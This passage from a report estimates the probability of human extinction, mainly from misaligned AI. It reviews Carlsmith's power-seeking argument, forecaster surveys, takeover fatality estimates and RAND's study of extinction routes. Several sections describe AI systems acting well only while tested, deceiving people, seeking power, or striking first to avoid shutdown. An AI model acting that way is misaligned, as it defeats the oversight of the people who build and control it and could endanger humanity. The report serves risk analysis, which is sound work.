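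Jaffe's group had relied on the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. In the first version of their review, they said that an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. They dropped the remark after Kent complained, and refined the limit to 1 in 100,000. Kent later pointed out that if the true risk were as high as the limit, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is not strong evidence against a risk of that size.

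Kent said that these are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero, but he wanted the limits to be lower. He argued for far less than 1 in 10^15 a year, or 1 in 10^22 if future generations count, based on a comparison with British rules on nuclear waste. Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts any risk smaller than the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes us out, about one in a billion. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. To the objection that his standard would stop a great deal of useful research, he accepted that it might delay or rule out some experiments, but thought that more research beforehand could almost certainly have greatly lowered RHIC's limits.

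The same questions came up about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. In 2003 its safety panel argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, but nobody had observed such evaporation. By 2008 the official safety case rested almost entirely on cosmic rays (*The Black Hole Case*, 2009). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that the Earth had already undergone cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

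A cosmic ray hits a planet at rest, though, so any black hole it makes would keep moving at great speed and might pass through. A black hole made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Ellis and colleagues answered that charged black holes would stop inside the Earth anyway. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop neutral ones too, and those stars have survived being hit by cosmic rays.

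### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of less than 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number can't be the actual risk. Call the disaster *X* and let *A* mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

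P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report estimates only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. In the earlier example, the chance of a mistake and the chance of disaster if there was one were both 1 in 1,000, so the second term, their product, is one in a million. Whether the report's estimate is one in a billion or 10^−40 makes almost no difference to the total.

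Mistakes are common enough that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error seems a modest estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. The strangelet argument of Dar and his colleagues took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance overall. Experts can also leave something out of an otherwise sound calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had ignored reactions involving one form of lithium.

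The weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. A flawed proof of safety doesn't make a black hole any more likely, so we should return to the probability we assigned before reading it. For a mechanism that needs several established theories to be wrong at once, that probability might be far below 1 in 1,000. The safety argument for RHIC, for example, did contain a flaw, but the risk still came out negligible after Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it.

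If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Kent cautions that the arguments from theory and from the Moon are not independent, because the second also relies on theory about how strangelets behave.

In *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, Hatfield (2022) tested two statistical methods that allow for unidentified errors. One assumes that any measurement may be completely wrong, and the other that it may be badly off. Both raised the estimated chance of extreme results by many orders of magnitude, and the two usually agreed to within about a factor of ten.

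Accelerators matter little to the total even so, because one in a million is 0.0001 percent. The same reasoning matters more for nanotechnology, where the low figure is a matter of opinion and not the result of a calculation. Suppose the Metaculus forecast of 0.01 percent has a 99 percent chance of being about right, and the 2008 survey's 5 percent has a 1 percent chance. The combined figure is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.06 percent,

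of which five sixths comes from the possibility that the newer forecasters are wrong. A range of 0.01 to 0.1 percent is reasonable for nanotechnology that people develop without help from a superhuman AI.

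## Assessing artificial intelligence

Many estimators rank AI above every other cause of extinction mainly because an AI system with plans of its own, unlike a famine or a disease, could keep working against the people trying to stop it. There are no past cases to count, so every estimate depends on an argument about what very capable machines would do and how well people would control them.

### The argument

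*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most careful version of the argument. People transformed the planet by planning, learning and cooperating, and the human brain is unlikely to be the best possible tool for any of these. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second. Unless something stops scientific progress, engineers will probably be able to build machines that plan and learn better than people do.

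An agent is a system that pursues objectives with the help of a model of the world. Whatever its objective, an agent will usually do better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. A capable agent that is misaligned, meaning that its objectives differ from what its makers intended, would therefore have a reason to gain power over people even if it did not hate them.

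Developers might build a dangerous AI system by accident. They search for a system that scores well on some measure of its behaviour, but they neither choose its objectives directly nor fully understand them. A system might behave well in tests because its objectives are good, or because behaving well gets it released. The second case requires the system to know when it is being tested, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists awareness of being in training or in use among the preconditions for the danger. Companies and governments that fear falling behind might also release a system they have doubts about.

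Once in use, a misaligned system could steal money, hire or deceive people, influence politics and develop new technology. Copies of it could coordinate better than human groups do. Much of this could look peaceful, since it could also gain power by selling useful services. People might die because they resisted, or because AI systems took over the land, energy and air that people need.

A common shortcut in arguing for AI risk is to compare people with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People also design and train AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out.

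### The objections

Some critics doubt that intelligence brings power. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years while human power has grown enormously, so most of that growth must have come from cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time, but rose by taking over existing institutions and inspiring loyalty or fear, which a machine without a body might find hard. This is a good reason to doubt that one clever machine would take over the world by thinking, but a weaker reason to doubt that thousands of copies would, if they share what they learn and can pay people to act for them.

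Others doubt that AI would have the kind of objectives the argument needs. People often settle for a good enough result or follow habits, and machines might too. Collections of narrow tools with no overall plan might also do most of the useful work. This looked more likely in 2021 than it does now that developers routinely build agents to carry out long tasks.

A third objection, and probably the most important, is that people would notice the problem and fix it. Weak systems would misbehave before strong ones did, and governments would respond with recalls, laws and perhaps bans. Carlsmith takes this seriously, noting that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power and that people have refrained from cloning humans. But he describes several ways correction could fail. AI could improve too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures, especially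 if AI does much of the research. Safe methods might cost more, putting careful developers at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, until it no longer risked being caught.

Carlsmith argues against the hope, held by some people, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to see what is right. He gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

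Participants in the 2022 tournament also raised practical doubts, which Hadshar summarises. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. It might find the resources it wanted in space. Governments might refuse to give it control of critical systems. Other participants answered that AI control would be too efficient for governments to refuse, that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it would only need to succeed once.

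### Ord's two factors

Ord's 1 in 10 for AI rests on a short calculation. In *The Precipice* he started from what he took to be the experts' overall view, that AI able to outperform people at almost every task has about a 1 in 2 chance of arriving within a century. His total then implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it does arrive:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Even odds of arrival now look much too low. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who thought an AI catastrophe likely and people who thought it very unlikely. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Progress since then has been fast. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, published in 2025, saw no sign that language models were still improving as they had in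 2022 and 2023, a judgement that 2026 has overturned. Ord remains more cautious than many. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and published by Wiblin (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably won't set off an explosion of intelligence. But his estimate covers a century, and a delay of ten or even thirty years barely affects it. With a 95 percent chance of arrival, the calculation becomes

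0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

Keeping the 1 in 5 estimate unchanged is an assumption. The estimate was an average over machines that might arrive at any time in the century, and an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control them. However, language models' grasp of human values had somewhat reassured Ord.

Nearly all the disagreement is now about what happens after superhuman AI arrives. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1 in 10 chance that it could gain power over humanity, 1 in 10 that it would have a reason to, and 1 in 10 that it would then kill everyone or keep control for good. The chance of catastrophe after arrival is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 5. With the same 95 percent chance of arrival, the total risk falls from 19 percent to 0.095 percent, a factor of 200. News about faster progress can at most double Ord's original figure, because the chance of arrival can't exceed 100 percent.

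In a survey after the tournament, organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction by AI when the same people made no such assumption. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume that such AI arrives. But the survey question, as she reports it, didn't mention AI as the cause, and both groups' answers match their medians for extinction from all causes in the tournament itself. Participants may therefore have only repeated their usual totals.

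### Carlsmith's six steps

A longer chain of steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own probabilities for the same steps in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The table shows both sets of estimates, with the running product after each step.

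| Step | Carlsmith | Product | Lifland | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 59% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 75% | 44% |
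| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 90% | 39% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 80% | 32% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 30% |

The two men agree about when the technology will arrive, but their totals differ by a factor of six. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain a failure that caused a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought it far from certain that a failure on that scale would lead to a complete loss of control, especially if AI improved gradually.

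Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent in May 2022 without publishing new numbers for each step. Updating only the technology and incentives steps, which progress has nearly settled, to 95 percent each gives a similar total of 8.9 percent.

His estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. Setting every step to its low or high value gave totals from 1 to 40 percent. He also warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

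Multiplying so many steps tends to bias the estimate downward, because people dislike giving very high probabilities. Six steps at 90 percent each give only 53 percent. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, control would have proved harder than its developers hoped, and that should make the next step more likely than it seems today. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

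Lifland's main complaint is that the chain focuses on a particular system going wrong, when safety requires that no developer ever releases a system that takes over. For example, if ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 65 percent. Lifland would start from the situations in which humanity is safe and estimate how likely people are to reach one. Carlsmith replied that this approach includes too much else, such as people misusing AI that works as intended, though he agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody releases a system that takes over.

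As a check, Carlsmith also compressed the argument into three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The check is weak because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. Short chains can also hide how many things must go wrong. Multiplying the steps is most useful for locating a disagreement and does little to settle which total is right. Estimates that use the same general approach go as low as 0.4 percent by 2070, a figure that *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports for Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. He nevertheless thinks the risk justifies major efforts to reduce it.

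### What similar events suggest

Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in a group of similar past events, called a reference class, and then adjust. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI. His results for a fifty-year period are below, with averages that give more weight to the cases he found more informative.

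| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species much cleverer than the others | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems in use by 2023 | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
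| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Different ways of combining them give probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of the resources people now control would pass to AI. The averages were 16 to 26 percent, far higher than for extinction, partly because he treats companies and governments, which control so much, as a kind of superhuman agent.

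The credibility of the extinction figures depends on the reference class. The class of inventions seems the most natural, but no invention has killed everyone, so the result comes from his starting assumption and the number of inventions he counted. After *n* harmless inventions, that assumption gives the next one a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of causing extinction. Seven inventions give 6.25 percent and 81 give 0.61 percent, close to the two ends of his range. Because of the same weakness, 77 years of nuclear weapons without extinction implied a 27 percent risk of extinction by 2100.

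The class of cleverer species produces the highest average and is also the most disputed. It compares humans to mammoths, which overstates the risk because mammoths had no part in designing their hunters, while people design AI. The class of asteroids and bioterrorists understates the risk, since an asteroid doesn't adapt when people defend themselves. Critics of the method are right that each side can pick the class it likes, but the exercise still shows what each side has to believe. Anyone whose estimate is far above 10 percent has to accept the comparison with other species or have an argument that overrides the historical record. An estimate below 0.01 percent requires treating AI as no more dangerous than an asteroid.

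### After a takeover, would everyone die?

The figures from Ord and Carlsmith are for existential catastrophe, so they include futures in which people survive under the control of machines. Turning them into a probability of extinction requires one more factor, and few people have tried to estimate it. Ryan Greenblatt did, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI at about 25 percent, and expects about half of the people then living to die. The 25 percent has three parts:

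- about 15 percent for extinction as a by-product of industry, if machines cover the Earth with factories, boil the oceans or dismantle the planet for materials;
- about 5 percent for killing during the takeover itself or to secure power afterwards;
- about 4 percent for an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that it amounts to the same thing.

Greenblatt argues that an AI that cared even slightly about people would probably spare them, because protecting them might delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It might care because of something it picked up in training, or because it expected to trade with others who cared, such as aliens. He gives an 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least slightly. He gives a 20 percent chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough, which could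 happen if the AI were in a great hurry, if rival AIs were racing each other, or if so small a priority never got done. The chance that slight concern exists and is enough is therefore about 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 percent.

A commenter on the notes accepts the framework but gives only a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even slightly about people. The commenter argues that if developers had managed to teach an AI to value people for their own sake, it probably wouldn't have taken over. If that is right and the rest of the reasoning holds, most takeovers would end in extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively and by accident as factories spread.

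The argument that an AI would care slightly about people is plausible but largely untestable, and parts of it, such as trade with aliens, are very speculative. The argument for certain extinction assumes that an AI would not care about people at all, although its developers would have tried to make it care and trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. A wide range is therefore appropriate. The table multiplies three estimates of the probability of a takeover by three estimates of the probability of extinction after one. Of the takeover estimates, 5.4 percent is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities up to humanity's loss of power, and the other two are Ord's original and updated figures, assuming that the catastrophe he had in mind consists entirely of takeover.

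| Chance of takeover | If 10% of takeovers end in extinction | If 25% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.5% | 9% |
| 19% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 17% |

Multiplying Ord's 1 in 10 by Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction given an AI takeover gives a 2.5 percent chance of extinction, slightly below the 3 percent that AI specialists gave in the tournament. Much of the apparent gap between Ord and the specialists arose because they were estimating different outcomes. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by the same 25 percent implies a 1.5 percent chance of takeover.

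The conversion leaves out extinction without a takeover, such as people using AI to make a pathogen, which this report counts under biotechnology. It also includes some extinction after 2100, because Greenblatt's 25 percent covers any extinction within 300 years of the takeover.

### Whether an AI would have the means

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation that became known for its work on nuclear strategy, left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and examined whether it could. The team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

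The team did not think an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, there would be too few to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everybody it reached. The AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves and kill them some other way.

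The third method was to heat the planet deliberately. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat and persist for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people make every year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. The methods could also be combined, for example if nuclear weapons destroyed the places a disease had missed.

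In every scenario, an AI would need to have human extinction as its goal, control the physical systems involved, deceive or persuade people for long enough to succeed, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident, and that developers have already seen AI capable of scheming and deception.

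The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the team had examined the wrong sequence of events, because conquerors rarely kill everybody to gain control. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill people by any method and over any length of time. The group also objects that nobody can list the methods available to an AI much more intelligent than the people assessing it.

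The point about sequence is right, and it weakens the reassurance. An AI in control of governments and factories would not have to hide what it was making, and no community could stay isolated from it forever. But critics fairly objected that the reply offered no concrete method of its own. The reply also doesn't address the last of the four requirements. An AI that killed everyone before machines could run the power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. Extinction would therefore have to wait until the economy could run without people, unless the AI made a mistake or didn't care whether it survived.

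That wait may not be long. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it expects good security practice to reduce the danger. Anyone estimating the probability of extinction by 2100 needs to estimate how soon robots could replace human maintenance workers, separately from when AI will match human thinking.

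### Why the two sides barely moved

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people worried about AI, all domain experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said that the arguments weren't what had changed their minds.

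The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about four things: how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Different expectations about AI's abilities in general don't explain it either, since both sides thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100.

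The two sides also started from different assumptions about the world. Sceptics thought that it usually changes slowly, so the sudden end of humanity would be very surprising. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of cleverer species has often been fatal for others, such as the large mammals of most continents. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. A reader of the project's summary thought this was almost unavoidable, because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while the other side can cite the historical record. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that an argument which fails to persuade a group of successful forecasters is probably not good enough.

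That reply deserves some weight, and so does further evidence from the 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports that among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent among all superforecasters. Among the best fifth of AI experts it was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent among all AI experts. But that fifth included only five experts, and the superforecasters did better than the experts mainly at predicting one another, perhaps only because they know one another well.

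The project looked for questions that would settle the matter sooner. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even this was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or roughly 1 percentage point out of more than 20. The same news could matter to one group and not the other, because sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI safe.

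The groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within a thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, large falls in population and widespread misery. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the sceptics' 30 percent would mean about a 2.7 percent chance by 2100, more than 20 times their figure for existential catastrophe. Most of the risk they see must therefore come after 2100 or involve outcomes less severe than existential catastrophe.

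A reader who can't tell which group is right should not simply adopt the lower number. Someone who gives the sceptics a 90 percent chance of being right and the worried group 10 percent arrives at

0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.1 percent,

and nearly all of it comes from the group that this person thinks is probably wrong. Getting below 0.5 percent requires a confidence of more than 98 percent in the sceptics.

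A 0.5 to 5 percent probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 seems reasonable. This corresponds to a 2 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, with a quarter of takeovers ending in extinction, and is 50 times the range for nuclear war or engineered pathogens. A higher estimate requires either a takeover that is more likely than in Ord's updated calculation or an AI with almost no reason to spare anyone. A lower estimate requires strong confidence that people will keep control of machines that outperform them at nearly everything.

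## Combining the causes and working out the share due to AI

Someone who has estimated the probability of extinction from each cause still has to combine the estimates into a total and decide how much of it to attribute to AI. Adding the probabilities counts some disasters twice, and "AI's share" can mean several things. For Ord's table, three reasonable rules give AI shares of 60, 54 and 51 percent.

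### From a list of risks to a total

Humanity can die out only once, so a plain sum counts twice any future in which two disasters would each have killed everyone. The remedy is to multiply the chances of survival, as with the 2008 survey's named causes. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on how long civilisations last, uses the same rule for the fraction of civilisations that survive several independent threats. The total risk is therefore

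1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the risk from one cause. Threats are independent if learning that one will strike tells you nothing about the others.

For the nine rows of Ord's table, where "surviving" also means avoiding permanent collapse and dystopia, the chance of surviving everything is

0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.9667 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 0.822,

where the factors stand for AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks, other human-made risks, the three rows at 1 in 1,000 and the two at 1 in 10,000. That leaves a total risk of 17.8 percent, between the plain sum of 19.0 and Ord's stated 16.7. If the two 1 in 30 rows were really 1 in 38, the formula would give his 1 in 6.

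Double counting matters only when the risks are large. It adds 1.1 percentage points to Ord's total but only about 0.0004 points to the superforecasters' total for named causes. Two independent risks of 50 percent each would add up to 100 percent, when the true total is 75 percent.

### Correlated risks

The formula is wrong if the risks are linked. With Ord's estimates, the total could be as low as 10 percent, if the other disasters struck only in futures where AI would destroy humanity's prospects anyway, or as high as 19 percent, if no two disasters struck in the same future.

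Most of the obvious links between risks make disasters more likely to occur together. Rival great powers that distrust each other are more likely to rush AI into use, keep missiles on alert and restart biological weapons programmes. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will handle dangerous technology well, in which case the risk is 2 percent from AI and 1.7 percent from everything else. Otherwise, the risks are 18 and 15.7 percent. These average 10 and 8.7 percent, as in Ord's table. The total risk is 3.7 percent in the first case and 30.9 percent in the second. The average total is 17.3 percent, half a point lower than if the risks were independent.

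Some causes instead make others less likely. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories would delay dangerous AI, so the two would coincide less often than if they were independent. This raises the total slightly. Even if AI and the other causes never coincided, it would rise only from 17.8 to 18.7 percent.

Uncertainty about which forecasters to believe also makes the risks correlated. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for disease and nuclear weapons. Combining each forecaster's risks first and then averaging the totals accounts for this correlation. Averaging the figures for each cause first and then applying the formula treats the causes as unrelated and gives a total that is slightly too high.

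### When the parts exceed the whole

The formula also assumes that the figures for separate causes are comparable, which depends on how people were thinking when they gave them. Unpacking bias, one of the two biases that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about, can make the probabilities people give for separate causes add up to more than the probability they give for extinction overall. The usual explanation comes from *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, which argues that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A more detailed description can raise the probability people give because it reminds them of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the others more vivid.

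Experts also give probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that add up to more than 100 percent. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for dying within a year of leaving it, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four has to happen, but the answers add up to 164 percent.

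To check whether people overrate whatever they are asked about, the team asked medical students about the same patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital and half the chance that he would die there, and the answers added up to 99 percent. People gave inflated estimates only when they judged one specific possibility against several unnamed ones.

Another of the experiments is more directly relevant to AI's share. Physicians at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for possible diagnoses. One group's list had two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The other group's list added three more diagnoses, which the short list had covered under "none of the above". Physicians with the short list gave a total of 50 percent to everything except the two original diagnoses, while those with the long list gave 69 percent. The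 estimate for gastroenteritis, one of the original two, was 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

Lists of extinction risks usually name AI but put less familiar dangers under "other". If forecasters behave like the physicians, they give AI too large a share when the list is short, and listing mirror bacteria or a permanent dictatorship separately would lower that share without any new evidence about AI. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend splitting broad categories until the possibilities are about equally specific.

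In most of the published extinction figures, though, the named causes combine to less than the total. This is true of the superforecasters, the 2008 survey and the tournament's experts, whose causes combine to 4.5 percent against a total of 6 percent. The lists leave some causes out, and medians need not add up, so this doesn't prove that the forecasters avoided the bias. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples of a category didn't change its judged probability, while listing unusual examples lowered it. Practised forecasters may see any particular way for everyone to die as unusual, so naming the causes could have lowered their estimates.

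The results of formal methods can also depend on how many threats are listed. *Universal Doomsday* assumes, before looking at any evidence, that every survival rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely for each threat. The chance of surviving *N* threats is then 1 in 2^*N*, which is 50 percent for one threat but about 0.2 percent for nine. The answer therefore depends largely on how finely the threats are divided.

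### Three rules for AI's share

The simplest rule is to divide the AI row by the stated total. For Ord, this headline ratio is 10/16.7, or 60 percent, which is the figure people usually quote. It can't be a share in the ordinary sense, because the same calculation for all nine rows gives shares that add up to 114 percent.

A better rule attributes each catastrophe to whichever cause strikes first. This requires an assumption about timing, and the easiest is that each cause has a constant yearly risk. The chance of escaping a cause for the whole century is then e^(−*λ*), where *λ* is the risk accumulated over the century, so *λ* = −ln(1 − *p*). Unlike the probabilities, the *λ*s can simply be added. For AI, *λ* is −ln(0.9) = 0.105. For all causes together it is −ln(0.8215) = 0.197. The chance that AI is the first to strike, given that something does, is

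0.1054 / 0.1966 = 54 percent.

This rule gives the probability most people have in mind, that AI was the cause if humanity's future has been destroyed. The answer depends slightly on timing. AI's share would be 10/17.8, or 56 percent, if all the danger from AI came before any of the other dangers, and 51 percent if it all came after them.

The remaining rule measures how far the total would fall if the risk from AI vanished. Dividing AI's survival chance out of the product gives 0.8215/0.9 = 0.913, so the other eight rows have a combined risk of 8.7 percent. The total would therefore fall by 17.8 − 8.7 = 9.1 points, or 51 percent. The fall is smaller than AI's own risk of 10 points because in some futures another disaster would strike anyway. For the same reason, the shares of all nine rows under this rule add up to only 94 percent.

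| Rule | Calculation for Ord's table | AI's share, Ord | AI's share, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline ratio | 10 / 16.7 | 60% | 38% |
| First cause to strike | 0.1054 / 0.1966 | 54% | 38% |
| Fall in the total without AI | (17.8 − 8.7) / 17.8 | 51% | 38% |

The choice of rule makes no visible difference for the superforecasters, whose risk estimates are small. Leaving out the half of their 1 percent total that they didn't assign to any cause matters much more, raising AI's share from 38 to 81 percent. The rules give very different answers for someone who expects disaster. If AI and everything else each carried a 50 percent risk, the headline ratio would be 67 percent, the first-to-strike share 50 percent and the fall in the total 33 percent.

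Decisions about how much to spend on AI safety should be based on how far the spending would lower the total risk, since that is what the world would gain. The gain depends on the other risks, because the chances of surviving each one multiply. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 percent, compared with 3.2 percent from raising the 40 percent to 80. When they asked people to divide a budget among several such risks, the participants spread the money too evenly. The effect is modest for risks of the size Ord estimates. Taking one percentage point off the AI risk lowers his total by 0.91 points, and taking one point off engineered pandemics lowers it by 0.85.

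An AI share of 51 percent doesn't mean that 51 percent of the money should go to reducing AI risk. Ord proposes dividing resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total when all the risks are equally easy to reduce, or when nobody knows which is easier. *A critique of The Precipice* traces this principle to an earlier article that stated it as a conjecture, without proof. It also questions whether the risks are equally easy to reduce. The biology of pandemics is fairly well understood, and most of the remaining work is in engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

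### Disasters with more than one cause

So far this report has treated each disaster as having a single cause, but many of the most likely ones involve AI together with something else. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the routes he listed include designing biological viruses. Adding a separate figure for engineered pandemics to his 10 percent might therefore count some of the same deaths twice.

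A war set off by drought can be classified by the direct cause of death, but deaths involving AI are better classified by who chose to kill. If an AI that had seized power killed people with a virus in pursuit of its own plans, the deaths belong under AI, because calling them a pandemic would hide the AI's role. If a person used an AI to design the virus, the deaths belong under engineered pandemics.

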